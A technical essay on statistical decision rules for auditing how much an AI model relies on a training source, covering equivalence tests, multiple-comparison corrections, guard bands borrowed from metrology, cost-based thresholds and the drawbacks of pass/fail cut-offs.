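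A developer who wants to show compliance needs enough runs to pass the equivalence test. With a standard deviation of 0.38 between pairs, a true reliance of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, about seven pairs give an 80% chance of passing. If the true reliance is 0.3, the same chance requires about 24 pairs. A small or noisy experiment makes this test harder to pass, whereas it makes the *TOFU* rule easier to pass.

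These tests are simple because they concern one average. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* considers a tolerance for the difference between whole distributions, but calls a practical test of this kind an open problem and proposes comparing three samples instead. Tests on averages miss sources that change only the spread between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure that change separately. An auditor could set a limit for it too, but five runs are far too few to estimate a variance well.

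### Testing many sources at once

If an auditor tests a million training examples at the 5% level and none has influence, about 50,000 will still be flagged as influential. If there are also 100 examples with real influence and the test flags them all, only about 0.2% of the flagged examples have real influence.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) applies this idea to regression, with a separate null hypothesis for each data point. It also deals with swamping, where influential points make harmless ones look influential. But for a million tests, the correction is so strict that a t-statistic from five paired runs would have to exceed about 88, compared with 2.13 for a single test.

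False discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged sources. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the share allowed. It then flags the sources with the first $k$ p-values.

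In an example with ten sources, five have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the other five have p-values above 0.20. Without correction, the first five are significant at 5%. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.005, which leaves two. With $q = 0.05$, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs for the five smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags four sources.

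The basic procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Provenance tests often share training runs, so an unusual set of runs can produce many false alarms at once. A version that works under any dependence between tests divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 14 for a million tests.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* uses knockoffs instead. Each training example gets a dummy partner that appears in the ablation masks at random but never enters training, so any weight the surrogate gives it is noise. If 40 real examples outweigh their dummies by some margin and four dummies outweigh their real partners by the same margin, about 10% of the 40 are probably false positives. The method guarantees a slightly relaxed form of false discovery control, which the researchers found worked better when few examples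 matter.

The knockoff method tests whether an effect is greater than zero. For an audit with a limit, the p-values should come from minimum-effect tests.

If a developer claims that every one of 20 sources is below the limit and has to pass an equivalence test for each, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. A false claim succeeds only if a source that breaches the limit passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But passing all 20 tests may be hard. If each has an 80% chance of success and they are independent, the chance of passing them all is about 1%.

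### When the source was chosen because it ranked first

The top-ranked source usually ranks first partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. If 1,000 sources all have zero reliance and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.97. An ordinary 95% interval around that estimate runs from 0.38 to 1.56, which wrongly excludes zero.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, ask how large the greatest influence in a data set would be under ordinary sampling variation. They study linear regression, where an exact formula gives the effect of removing any set of data points. They divide the rest of the data into blocks, find the greatest influence in each, and fit a distribution for maxima. For light-tailed data, or sets that grow with the sample, this is the Gumbel distribution. Small sets in heavy-tailed data need the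 Fréchet distribution, which makes very large maxima more likely. With a Gumbel distribution of location $a$ and scale $b$, the p-value for an influence $\Delta$ is

$$p = 1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\Delta - a)/b}\big)$$

One of their examples is a disputed finding that rugged terrain helps African economies compared with economies elsewhere. The Seychelles have an influence of 0.077 on this result, and the fitted distribution has a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. The published table has a value below $10^{-16}$, which doesn't match these parameters, but the conclusion is the same. The Seychelles and Lesotho together have an influence of 0.046 and a p-value of 0.216, so chance could easily explain their influence.

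Large effects can be unsurprising under this test. In a data set on law students, 77 of the 20,800 data points reverse the sign of a coefficient, but Konrad and Kuschnig find their influence within the expected range. A set of 17 points had a smaller effect, but its influence was excessive, with a p-value of 0.019. An audit limit applies even to common effects, so a source can breach it without being statistically unusual. The test measures variation from drawing new data, not from training seeds, and it doesn't yet extend to neural networks.

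Other methods correct the interval for the winner. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose an interval that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between candidates, which suits sources that share training runs, and it extends to the top $k$. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the selection. They report selections nearly as good as an ordinary top-$k$ list, with intervals shorter than those from existing methods.

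The simplest solution is to confirm the result on fresh runs. The auditor ranks the sources with one set of runs, writes down which source to test, and then estimates the model's reliance on it with new seeds. The luck that put the source first doesn't carry over to the new runs, so the ordinary interval and both tests are valid again. An auditor who tests the top ten sources this way has to correct for ten tests instead of a million. With five fresh pairs for each source, this lowers the Bonferroni multiplier from 88 to 4.60.

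To confirm a finding, the auditor should remove the source and retrain the model, or delete the source from the prompt, because repeating the scoring method would repeat its systematic errors. If the minimum-effect test fails on the fresh runs, the auditor can't report a breach, but still needs an equivalence test to clear the source.

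## Turning an estimate into pass, fail or inconclusive

An auditor who has estimated reliance still has to decide what to report. In the earlier example, five pairs of training runs gave a mean reliance of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.17. Suppose the audit standard allows at most 0.5. The estimate is above the limit, but whether the auditor should report a breach depends on how much risk of error the standard allows. Metrology, the science of measurement, has detailed rules for this step because inspectors have to pass or fail scales, machine parts and water samples using imperfect instruments.

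### The limit and the decision rule

The main reference is *Evaluation of measurement data*, a 2012 guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It separates the limit, which applies to the true value, from the decision rule, which specifies how to allow for measurement error when comparing a measured value with the limit. In one of its examples, a regulation caps mercury in waste water at 10 nanograms per litre. The cap is based on the harm mercury does, so a better instrument would change only the decision rule, because inspectors could trust measurements closer to the cap.

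OIML treats the choice of a limit as a business or policy decision. In a provenance audit, the limit should depend on how much harm the reliance would do. Suppose a purchasing assistant would choose between two suppliers with equal probability if it had never trained on a withdrawn price list. A reliance of 0.5 in log-odds raises the probability of one supplier from 50% to 62%, so about 12 more orders in every 100 go to that supplier because of the list. If the people who set the standard can accept 12 but no more, the limit is 0.5. A reliance of 0.5 has much less effect on an answer that the model is almost certain to give anyway, so it is better to agree on the tolerable harm first and then convert it to log-odds.

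Even a ban needs a limit above zero, because no number of runs can show that reliance is exactly zero. Food safety has a similar problem with nandrolone, a steroid that farmers are banned from using to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so OIML's example uses a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre.

Setting the limit at the smallest reliance the audit can detect would be a mistake, because adding training runs would make the limit stricter even though the harm from a given reliance had not changed.

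### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Under the simplest decision rule, called simple acceptance, the auditor passes the system if the estimate is at or below the limit and fails it otherwise. The rule does not use the standard error. If the estimate is almost exactly at the limit, the finding has about a 50% chance of being wrong, whether it is a pass or a fail.

Laboratories therefore usually combine simple acceptance with a cap on the uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, gives an example in which the half-width of the 95% interval must be less than a third of the limit. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's national accreditation body, says that simple acceptance alone is not a valid decision rule.

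With a limit of 0.5, capping the half-width at one third of the limit would require a half-width below 0.167. The five pairs of runs have a half-width of 0.47, and the auditor would need 23 pairs with the same spread to meet the cap. This would narrow the range of doubtful estimates, but if an estimate fell at the limit, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the true value was above or below it.

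A guard band reduces the risk by moving the decision point away from the limit. With a ceiling on reliance, there are two ways to use one:

- Under guarded acceptance, the auditor passes the system only if the estimate is below the limit by at least the guard band. This lowers the chance of a false pass, which metrologists call the consumer's risk.
- Under guarded rejection, the auditor fails the system only if the estimate is above the limit by at least the guard band. This lowers the chance of a false fail, which they call the producer's risk.

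Traffic police use guarded rejection. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. The screening test for nandrolone requires only 95% confidence, and a suspect sample leads to a second test instead of a penalty. The laboratory measured its error with ten samples, so it multiplies its standard deviation of 0.20 by 1.83, the one-sided 95% multiplier for ten observations. This gives a guard band of 0.37, so any sample at 2.37 or above is suspect.

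ILAC lists common guard bands and their risks, assuming the standard error is well known. Five runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the same guard bands protect much less against a false pass. The table shows the chance of a false pass when the estimate is at the edge of the guard band.

| Guard band in standard errors | Standard error well known | Standard error from five runs |
|---|---|---|
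| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1.66 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2% |
| 6 | About 1 in a billion | 0.2% |

An auditor who copied the 1.66 from an engineering standard would therefore accept nearly twice the intended risk. A 5% risk with five runs requires a guard band of 2.13 standard errors.

These guard bands cover random error but not bias. OIML assumes the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows about. TRAK totals and LASSO weights don't meet this condition until the auditor has calibrated them on known sources. The standard error must then include the error that remains after calibration.

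### Three findings from five runs

If the auditor uses both kinds of guard band, there are three possible findings. In the five-run example, the guard band for a 5% risk is $2.13 \times 0.17 = 0.36$, and the rule is:

- fail at 0.86 or above
- pass at 0.14 or below
- inconclusive in between.

The estimate of 0.90 is a fail. (This is the same as applying the minimum-effect test and the equivalence test together.)

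If 0.5 were a floor, as it might be for a hospital that requires its assistant to rely on the patient's record, the auditor would reverse the findings, passing the system at 0.86 or above and failing it at 0.14 or below. In OIML's example of a floor, a soft-drink container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kPa. If a container bursts at a measured 509.7 kPa, with a standard error of 8.6 kPa, the probability that it met the requirement is about 99%.

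The direction of the threshold also determines whether a known bias helps or hurts the developer. Influence functions and surrogates with a penalty tend to underestimate reliance, which helps the developer when the threshold is a ceiling. When it is a floor, the same bias hurts a developer whose system uses the required source properly.

A standard can also set both a floor and a ceiling, for instance to make a tutoring system use a textbook without merely repeating it. Guard bands then narrow the passing range at both ends. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 and a guard band of 0.36, only estimates between 0.86 and 1.14 would pass.

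Some standards will have no inconclusive category, so every result between 0.14 and 0.86 must count as a pass or a fail. Suppose the limit is again a ceiling of 0.5 and the audit uses five pairs of runs. If these results count as fails, a developer whose true reliance is 0.3, well within the limit, would fail about three audits out of four. If they count as passes, a developer whose true reliance is 0.7 would pass about three out of four. More runs would lower both error rates, whereas changing the guard band can only lower one by raising the other.

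ILAC describes a compromise with four findings: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional findings cover estimates within the guard band and show which side of the limit the estimate is on. For an audit, this seems worse than reporting "inconclusive" with the estimate and its interval, because a developer will probably advertise a conditional pass as a pass, though the chance that the pass is wrong can be close to 50%.

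The audit standard has to specify what follows an inconclusive finding. Metrology doesn't settle this. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, for example, explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. The obvious next step is more runs, but someone has to pay for them, so the standard also needs a default for when nobody does.

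The default affects how carefully the parties will measure. If an inconclusive finding has no consequences, a developer with something to hide benefits from doing few, noisy runs. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids part of this problem by giving every laboratory the same guard band, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts, so a laboratory can't change its decision point by measuring less precisely. An audit standard could similarly require a standard error of at most 0.1, which would take 15 pairs if the standard deviation between pairs is 0.38.

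The standard should specify the rule, rather than leaving it to the contract between the developer and the auditor. ILAC expects a laboratory's customer to specify the rule because the customer bears the risk of a wrong result. That reasoning doesn't apply to an audit that the developer pays for, because the developer is harmed by a false fail, but a false pass harms users or the owners of withdrawn data.

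### Why the rule has to come first

The two-sided 95% interval for the five pairs runs from 0.43 to 1.37. It contains the limit of 0.5, so an auditor who requires the whole interval to be above the limit for a fail would call the result inconclusive. Under the one-sided 5% rule, the same result is a fail.

Both rules are reasonable. For a system exactly at the limit, the one-sided rule gives a false fail 5% of the time and the two-sided rule 2.5% of the time. But an auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the estimate is also choosing the finding. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because a result can conform under one guard band and not under another.

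Auditors can fix the limit and its unit, the formula for the guard band, the number of runs and the treatment of an inconclusive result in advance. The decision points depend on the spread of the results, so they can't be set until the results are in. If the five pairs had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.38, the guard band would be 0.57, and an estimate of 0.90 would be inconclusive.

With more runs, the choice between the two rules would matter less. If ten pairs had the same mean and spread, the two-sided interval would be 0.63 to 1.17, and both rules would give a fail. Under the one-sided rule, the inconclusive range would shrink from 0.14–0.86 to about 0.28–0.72.

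However, adding runs only when the first result is inconclusive raises the error rate, because the system can then fail by chance on either test. If an auditor tests after five pairs and again after ten, using a 5% rule both times, a system exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of a false fail. To keep the total below 5%, the auditor can plan both tests in advance and allow a 2.5% chance of a false fail on each. The multiplier is then 2.78 for the first test and 2.26 for the second, the same as for two-sided 95% intervals. Under this plan, an estimate of 0.90 from five pairs is inconclusive, so the auditor trains five more.

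### What the two errors cost

The usual 5% is a convention. If the parties can estimate the cost of each error, they can work out how sure the auditor should be. Let $p$ be the probability that reliance exceeds the limit, given the data. Let $C_1$ be the cost of failing a system that complies and $C_2$ the cost of missing a breach. On average, a fail costs $(1-p)\,C_1$ and a pass costs $p\,C_2$. The auditor should therefore fail the system when

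$$(1-p)\,C_1 \le p\,C_2, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p \ge \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

For a floor, $p$ is the probability that reliance is below the limit.

To calculate $p$, the auditor needs a prior, which describes how likely each level of reliance seemed before the runs. A flat prior treats all levels as equally likely. In the five-run example, the estimate is $(0.90 - 0.50)/0.17 = 2.35$ standard errors above the limit. With a flat prior and the t-distribution for five observations, $p$ is about 0.96. The auditor should fail the system unless a false fail is more than about 24 times as bad as a missed breach.

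This calculation also shows what the common rules assume about costs.

| Rule | $p$ needed for a fail | Cost of a false fail relative to a missed breach | Does 0.90 from five pairs fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0.50 | Equal | Yes |
| One-sided 5% rule | 0.95 | 19 times | Yes |
| Two-sided 95% interval | 0.975 | 39 times | No |
| The 99.9% rule for speeding | 0.999 | 999 times | No |

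A ratio of 19 may be sensible for an audit that could end in a public accusation. It is hard to defend if a fail only requires the developer to investigate further, while a missed breach leaves private medical records in use.

The prior can matter as much as how bad each error is. Suppose earlier audits of similar withdrawn data sets found true reliance centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that fewer than 5% of those systems would be above a limit of 0.5. This prior lowers the probability that the audited system exceeds the limit from 0.96 to about 0.57, because five runs with an uncertain standard error aren't enough to outweigh it. The auditor would still fail the system if the two errors were equally bad, but not if a false fail were twice as bad.

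A developer has an interest in choosing a prior that makes breaches look rare, so an auditor should agree on the prior in advance and report the result from a flat prior alongside the result from the agreed one.

ILAC makes a related distinction between global risk, which is the average chance of a wrong decision over many items, and specific risk, which is the chance for one particular item. Global risk is low when most items are far from the limit, so a rule can have a global risk of 2% and still be wrong almost half the time for an item near the limit. Global risk suits a company that manages thousands of measuring instruments, but a finding about one named system needs the specific risk.

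The cost rule can include a third option, which is to do more runs. Suppose a false fail costs $1,000,000, a missed breach costs $400,000, and enough runs to settle the matter cost $20,000. With only two options, the auditor should fail the system if $p$ is at least 0.71, so 0.96 is a clear fail. But that fail has an expected cost of about $39,000, and more runs are cheaper. With all three options, the auditor should fail the system only if $p$ is at least 0.98, pass it if $p$ is at most 0.05, and otherwise continue. The inconclusive range should be wide when runs are cheap and narrow when they are expensive. (If the extra runs might not settle the matter, their real cost is higher.)

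### Verdicts that change from run to run

Many audits will have only one pair of training runs to work with. Applied to a single pair, simple acceptance gives a verdict that can easily change with the seed. Suppose the true average reliance is $r$, the limit is $L$, and single-pair results are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a single pair is above the limit is

$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - L}{\sigma}\right)$$

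where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent pairs give opposite verdicts with probability $2q(1-q)$. This is 50% if the true reliance is at the limit, 27% if it is one standard deviation away, and 4% if it is two standard deviations away.

The five results in the example were 0.9, 1.4, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. At a limit of 0.5, four fail and one passes, so four of the ten possible pairs of results give conflicting verdicts.

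Averaging makes repeat verdicts more consistent if the true reliance is some distance from the limit. If the true reliance is 0.90, two single-pair verdicts differ about 25% of the time, but two verdicts based on five pairs each differ only 2% of the time. At the limit itself, two audits that use simple acceptance reach opposite verdicts half the time, however many runs go into each. Under the rule with three findings, each audit of a system at the limit has a 5% chance of a pass and a 5% chance of a fail, so the chance that one audit passes the system and another fails it is only 0.5%. Most of the audits are inconclusive, which is the right finding for a system that close to the limit.

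Experiments on membership inference show how unstable such verdicts can be in language models. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of about 16.8 million text samples. They attacked each model, using the others as references. The attack compares the target model's loss on a sample with the losses of reference models that trained on it and of those that didn't. If the resulting probability of membership is above 0.5, the verdict is "member".

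For samples that were in the training data, this probability averaged 0.543. Its standard deviation across target models averaged 0.143 per sample. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many verdicts can easily flip with the random seed and the choice of target model. If a sample had these average values and a normal spread, the attack would give the right verdict for about 62% of the models and opposite verdicts for two models 47% of the time. Other samples were easier, with average probabilities above 0.6.

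The target models in this experiment also trained on different halves of the data, so seed variance isn't the only reason for the flips. Membership also doesn't establish reliance, because a model may have trained on a text that has almost no effect on the audited answer. Still, the experiment shows that an attack's overall success can look stable even when its verdicts on single samples change. In a related test with 16 target models of the same size, overall success was similar for all of them, but the attack failed badly on one model when the false alarm rate had to be very low.

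A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of the membership study, had earlier studied the same problem with others in fair classification, where models predict things such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They measured self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different resamples of the data give a person the same label. For some people it was so low that the label was effectively arbitrary. To address this, they combined many models and gave no label when the models disagreed too much, which is similar to an inconclusive finding. The five pairs of runs in the example have a self-consistency of 0.6 at a limit of 0.5.

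### Precedents in AI and employment audits

Audits of differential privacy have a strict way of handling error. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. To test a claimed value of $\varepsilon$, the auditor attacks the system many times and counts how often the attack correctly detects a record (hits) and how often it reports one that isn't there (false alarms). In the simplest version of the guarantee, the hit rate can't be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate, so

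$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{lower bound on the hit rate}}{\text{upper bound on the false-alarm rate}}$$

with a confidence bound for each rate. If the developer claims $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bounds are 0.30 and 0.06, the true value is at least $\ln 5 = 1.61$, and the claim is false. If the bounds are 0.10 and 0.06, the result is only 0.51. That doesn't confirm the claim, because a better attack might find more leakage. This kind of audit can give a fail or an inconclusive finding but never a pass.

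If a provenance audit measures reliance directly, by retraining or by deleting a passage from the prompt, its interval has an upper bound as well as a lower one. The same caution still applies if the auditor tests for reliance in only a few prompts.

The four-fifths rule in US employment law sets a clear limit but is vague about error. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a hiring rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 male applicants and 7 of 20 female applicants. The rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio is 0.70, which is below the limit. Hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, which meets it. Under the guidelines, a difference that breaches the limit may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers, and one within the limit may count if it is statistically and practically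 significant. These exceptions leave room for judgement, but they also mean that two auditors with the same data can reach different findings.

The most direct precedent for data attribution is the pass mark in *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026). The software records gradients during training, so developers can calculate attribution scores later without another pass through the data. One application combines these scores to find which source table matters most for a prediction. Nautival set the pass mark before the test. The method had to identify the right source at least 10 percentage points more often than random guessing and at least 5 points more often than the best trivial baseline.

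This pass mark tests whether Traceprop ranks sources better than simpler methods do, not whether any model relies too much on a single source. It is still a useful example because it has a limit, was set before the results, and uses repeated runs.

Nautival reports that the method passed on three of four data sets. The published gains over a simple gradient baseline were 16.4 points on COMPAS (criminal records), 5.0 on Lending Club and 4.2 on Home Credit (both loans), and −2.2 on a bank marketing survey. If this baseline was the best trivial one, the Home Credit gain falls short of the required 5 points. Its p-value of 0.008 is evidence that the gain is above zero, not that it is at least 5 points.

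The p-values also give rough standard errors. Under a one-sided 5% rule for the 5-point mark, COMPAS clearly passes and the bank survey clearly fails. Home Credit is inconclusive, since a gain of 4.2 points with a standard error of about 1.4 is compatible with a true gain on either side of the mark. Lending Club is almost exactly at the mark. Only one of the four clearly passes, compared with three when the gains are tested against zero instead of 5.

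No AI audit law in force appears to limit how much a model may rely on a particular source. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Auditors must report the ratios between groups' selection rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which covers where the data came from but not how much any answer depends on it.

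Traceprop can export its scores in a format that Nautival links to Article 26 of the same Act. That article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically. It doesn't mention attribution scores or set a maximum for them, and Nautival gives December 2027 as the start of enforcement. For now, an auditor has to take the limit from a contract, a settlement or the developer's published commitment. These documents usually state in words what a model may use, so the parties have to convert that wording into a numerical limit before the first run.

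## Whether a threshold brings categorical labels back

Researchers introduced graded scores to replace labels such as "retrieved" and "memorised", but a pass mark seems to bring categorical labels back as "pass" and "fail". Suppose the limit is 0.5, and true reliance on a withdrawn price list is 0.49 for one purchasing assistant and 0.51 for another. If each would choose a certain supplier half the time without the list, the list raises that probability to 62.0% for the first and 62.5% for the second. With enough training runs, an auditor would pass the first and fail the second. A buyer who sees only the verdicts may well conclude that the second model memorised the list and the first didn't.

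### What a cut-off throws away

Medical statisticians have long made a similar complaint about researchers who split patients into "high" and "low" groups. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, point out that this treats patients just either side of the cut-off as very different and ignores large differences within each group. Splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median loses about as much statistical power as discarding a third of the patients.

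A cut-off loses more information the further it is from the median. By the usual formula, a median split keeps 64% of the information, but a limit that only 5% of systems exceed keeps about 22%. A regulator who collected only pass and fail verdicts would therefore learn little about what makes reliance high.

This loss occurs only if someone uses the categories in a further calculation. In the earlier example with five pairs of training runs, a t-test on the five results gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for reliance above 0.5. If the auditor first marks each result as above or below the limit, the test can use only the fact that four of the five were above it. A system exactly at the limit would have at least four runs above it 19% of the time (if results vary symmetrically), so the evidence of a breach is no longer significant. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies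 (REMARK)* makes the same distinction in cancer research, where doctors need categories to make decisions but statisticians don't need them for the analysis. An auditor should do the calculations with the original numbers and apply the limit once, to the final result.

Forensic scientists call the sudden change of conclusion at a threshold the cliff effect. For example, toxicologists test hair for ethyl glucuronide, which the body makes from alcohol. The Society of Hair Testing advises that more than 30 picograms per milligram "strongly suggests" chronic excessive drinking. Biedermann, Taroni and colleagues (2018), in *Critical analysis of forensic cut-offs and legal thresholds*, object that a result of 31 gets the same wording as any higher result, and that it is unclear what to conclude from 29.

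In *A comment on the PCAST report* (2016), Morrison, Kaye and colleagues make a similar objection to a procedure that a US presidential advisory council recommended, in which examiners first declare a match or a non-match, then report how often such declarations are wrong. They point out that ordinary variation can put two specimens from the same source on opposite sides of the threshold, and the examiner will then reach very different conclusions about them.

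People can also forget what a cut-off was for. According to Wasserstein (2019), the economist Francis Edgeworth used statistical significance in 1885 to mean that a result deserved a closer look. Many researchers came to treat it as the border between real effects and absent ones. In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) and more than 800 signatories asked researchers to keep p-values but stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. Other auditors could similarly misread a limit of 0.5 if they copied the number without the harm calculation behind it.

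### The memorisation cut-off of 0.25

In their study of image classifiers, Feldman and Zhang used two cut-offs to find pairs of images in which memorising a training image helped the model classify a similar test image. The training image needed a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

The cut-off of 0.15 was chosen from several values to make the selection repeatable across two runs on CIFAR-100, each with 2,000 models. At 0.15, the runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. With more models, a lower cut-off would presumably have been just as repeatable, so the right value depends on the amount of noise.

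The 0.25 threshold is less well justified. Feldman and Zhang call it "a significant level of memorization" and add that this choice matters less because selection bias hardly affects it. That is enough justification for using 0.25 as a filter, but they also use it to count memorised images. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, 18,099 scored above 0.25 with fully trained networks, compared with 38 when they retrained just the last layer. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. A slightly different cut-off would probably not have changed this conclusion, because the difference between the two counts is so large.

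Saying that networks memorise 36% of CIFAR-100 would be different, because that percentage depends directly on the cut-off of 0.25, and the experiments don't show that the way a network learns an image changes at that value. Feldman and Zhang used 0.3 for their main ImageNet figure.

Some later work has kept the two labels. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) uses the same estimates to study where classes take shape in a network for "typical and memorized examples". The labels are convenient for comparing two ends of a scale, but readers can easily take them to mean that there are two kinds of example.

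### Verdicts and labels

The best reply to the objection is that a finding is an action taken for a purpose. "Fail" means that the developer has to retrain the model, pay compensation or investigate further, whereas "memorised" is a claim about how the model produced its answer. A reliance of 0.9 can fail a standard for medical records and pass one for published cookbooks, because the same reliance does more harm with medical records. These verdicts are consistent, but it would be contradictory to say that the model memorised the source under one standard and not under the other.

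A cut-off is a decision rule if the people who set it would move it when the consequences of a mistake changed, and a label if they mean it to hold for every purpose. Most US states set the blood alcohol limit at 0.08% for ordinary drivers and 0.04% for drivers of heavy trucks. Alcohol affects both groups in the same way, but the limit is lower for truck drivers because their accidents can do more damage.

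Biedermann and colleagues accept legal thresholds of this kind, although they reject the cut-off for hair. A drink-driving law prohibits the concentration itself, so the limit applies even to someone who can still drive well at 0.09%. No law prohibits a hair value of 31, and scientists use the cut-off only as a proxy for whether the person drinks too much. By the same reasoning, an auditor can report that reliance exceeds a contractual limit of 0.5, but cannot conclude from this that the model memorised the source.

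Calling a conclusion a decision isn't enough, however. A US working group on fingerprints adopted the word "decision" for what examiners had presented as proof that a mark came from a particular person. *The decisionalization of individualization* (Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni, 2016) cites research that found only the word had changed. The group itself said it did not rely on decision theory.

Examiners often object that nobody can put numbers on the consequences. Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni answer that the theory needs only one number that is hard to choose. Both correct outcomes get a value of 1 and the worst outcome gets 0, which leaves only the other error to value. For an audit in which a false fail is the worst outcome, let $u$ be the value of a missed breach. The auditor should then fail the system if the probability $p$ of a breach satisfies

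$$p \ge \frac{1}{2-u}$$

This is the earlier cost rule with $C_1 = 1$ and $C_2 = 1-u$. Setting $u = 0.95$ gives a threshold of about 0.95, close to the usual 5% rule, while $u = 0.5$ gives about 0.67. If a standard states $u$, readers can see how the rule would change with the costs. If it requires 95% confidence without giving a reason, they can't easily tell whether the rule serves the audit's purpose or is just a habit.

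Reliances of 0.49 and 0.51 still lead to opposite verdicts, because an auditor with only two available actions has to switch from one to the other somewhere. This does little damage if the limit is well chosen, since a reliance of 0.51 is hardly more harmful than one of 0.49. The abrupt change matters more when the penalty is large and fixed, such as a fine of $1,000,000 for any breach. A fine proportional to the excess over the limit would remove it by starting at zero, but some consequences, such as withdrawing a model, can't be scaled.

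### Fixing the rule before the runs

A cut-off that moves with the costs could give a developer an excuse to move it after seeing the result. This risk is a reason to take seriously Ioannidis's defence of fixed rules in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses* (2019), a response to Amrhein and colleagues. Medicine can't avoid yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to license a drug. Ioannidis argues that without a threshold, researchers can claim that almost any result fits what they already believed, and can always deny that a later study has refuted them. In an audit, a developer could likewise call 0.56 "essentially at the limit", and a critic could call 0.44 "close to a breach".

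The medical literature also shows that a cut-off chosen from the data can change with the analysis. Royston and colleagues looked for the age that best separated high-risk from low-risk patients in a trial on liver disease. The best cut-off was 45 when they considered age alone, but 65 after they adjusted for treatment and three other factors. Trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one with the smallest p-value also raises the rate of false positives from 5% to between 25% and 50%. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, accepts that categories are sometimes useful, provided researchers define them without looking at the data.

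A threshold can be fixed in advance and still reflect the costs of errors, because the parties usually know those costs before the first run. Ioannidis recommends building them into the threshold in advance. Mayo (2019), another defender of thresholds, says that researchers should balance the two error rates according to context instead of always using 0.05, and should report the p-value as well as the verdict. Two audit standards can therefore set different thresholds, but the threshold for a given audit has to stay the same once the runs begin.

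Fixing a threshold in advance prevents one kind of manipulation, but the threshold can still be a bad one, so it needs its own justification. Ioannidis himself calls the 0.05 threshold weak and easy to abuse.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the score and its interval with the verdict, as in "Fail: reliance 0.90, 95% interval 0.43 to 1.37, limit 0.5". Readers with a different purpose can then apply a different limit. But publishing the interval will lead to more argument. In this example, the developer will point out that the interval includes the limit, although the result is a fail under the one-sided rule. Many readers will also remember only the first word, so the auditor should write "above the limit" and avoid "memorised".

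Another remedy is to use more than two grades. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) notes that little information may be lost with four or five groups. But *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that someone then has to choose the number and position of the cut-offs. The table assumes that true reliance is normally distributed across systems and that all tiers are the same size.

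| Tiers | Boundaries | Information kept | Systems within 0.1 standard deviations of a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 79% | 15% |
| 4 | 3 | 86% | 21% |
| 5 | 4 | 90% | 27% |

Moving from two tiers to five keeps much more information, but it more than triples the share of systems close to a boundary. Crossing a boundary matters less, though, when the tiers are narrower.

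Every boundary also needs its own guard band, which is 0.36 in the five-run example. Suppose the tiers have boundaries at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. An estimate has to be at least 0.86 to be clearly above 0.5, and at most 0.64 to be clearly below 1.0. No estimate meets both conditions, so the auditor can never place a system in the tier between 0.5 and 1.0. With the same spread, the auditor would need at least nine pairs of runs to place any system in that tier, and with nine pairs could do so only for estimates very close to 0.75.

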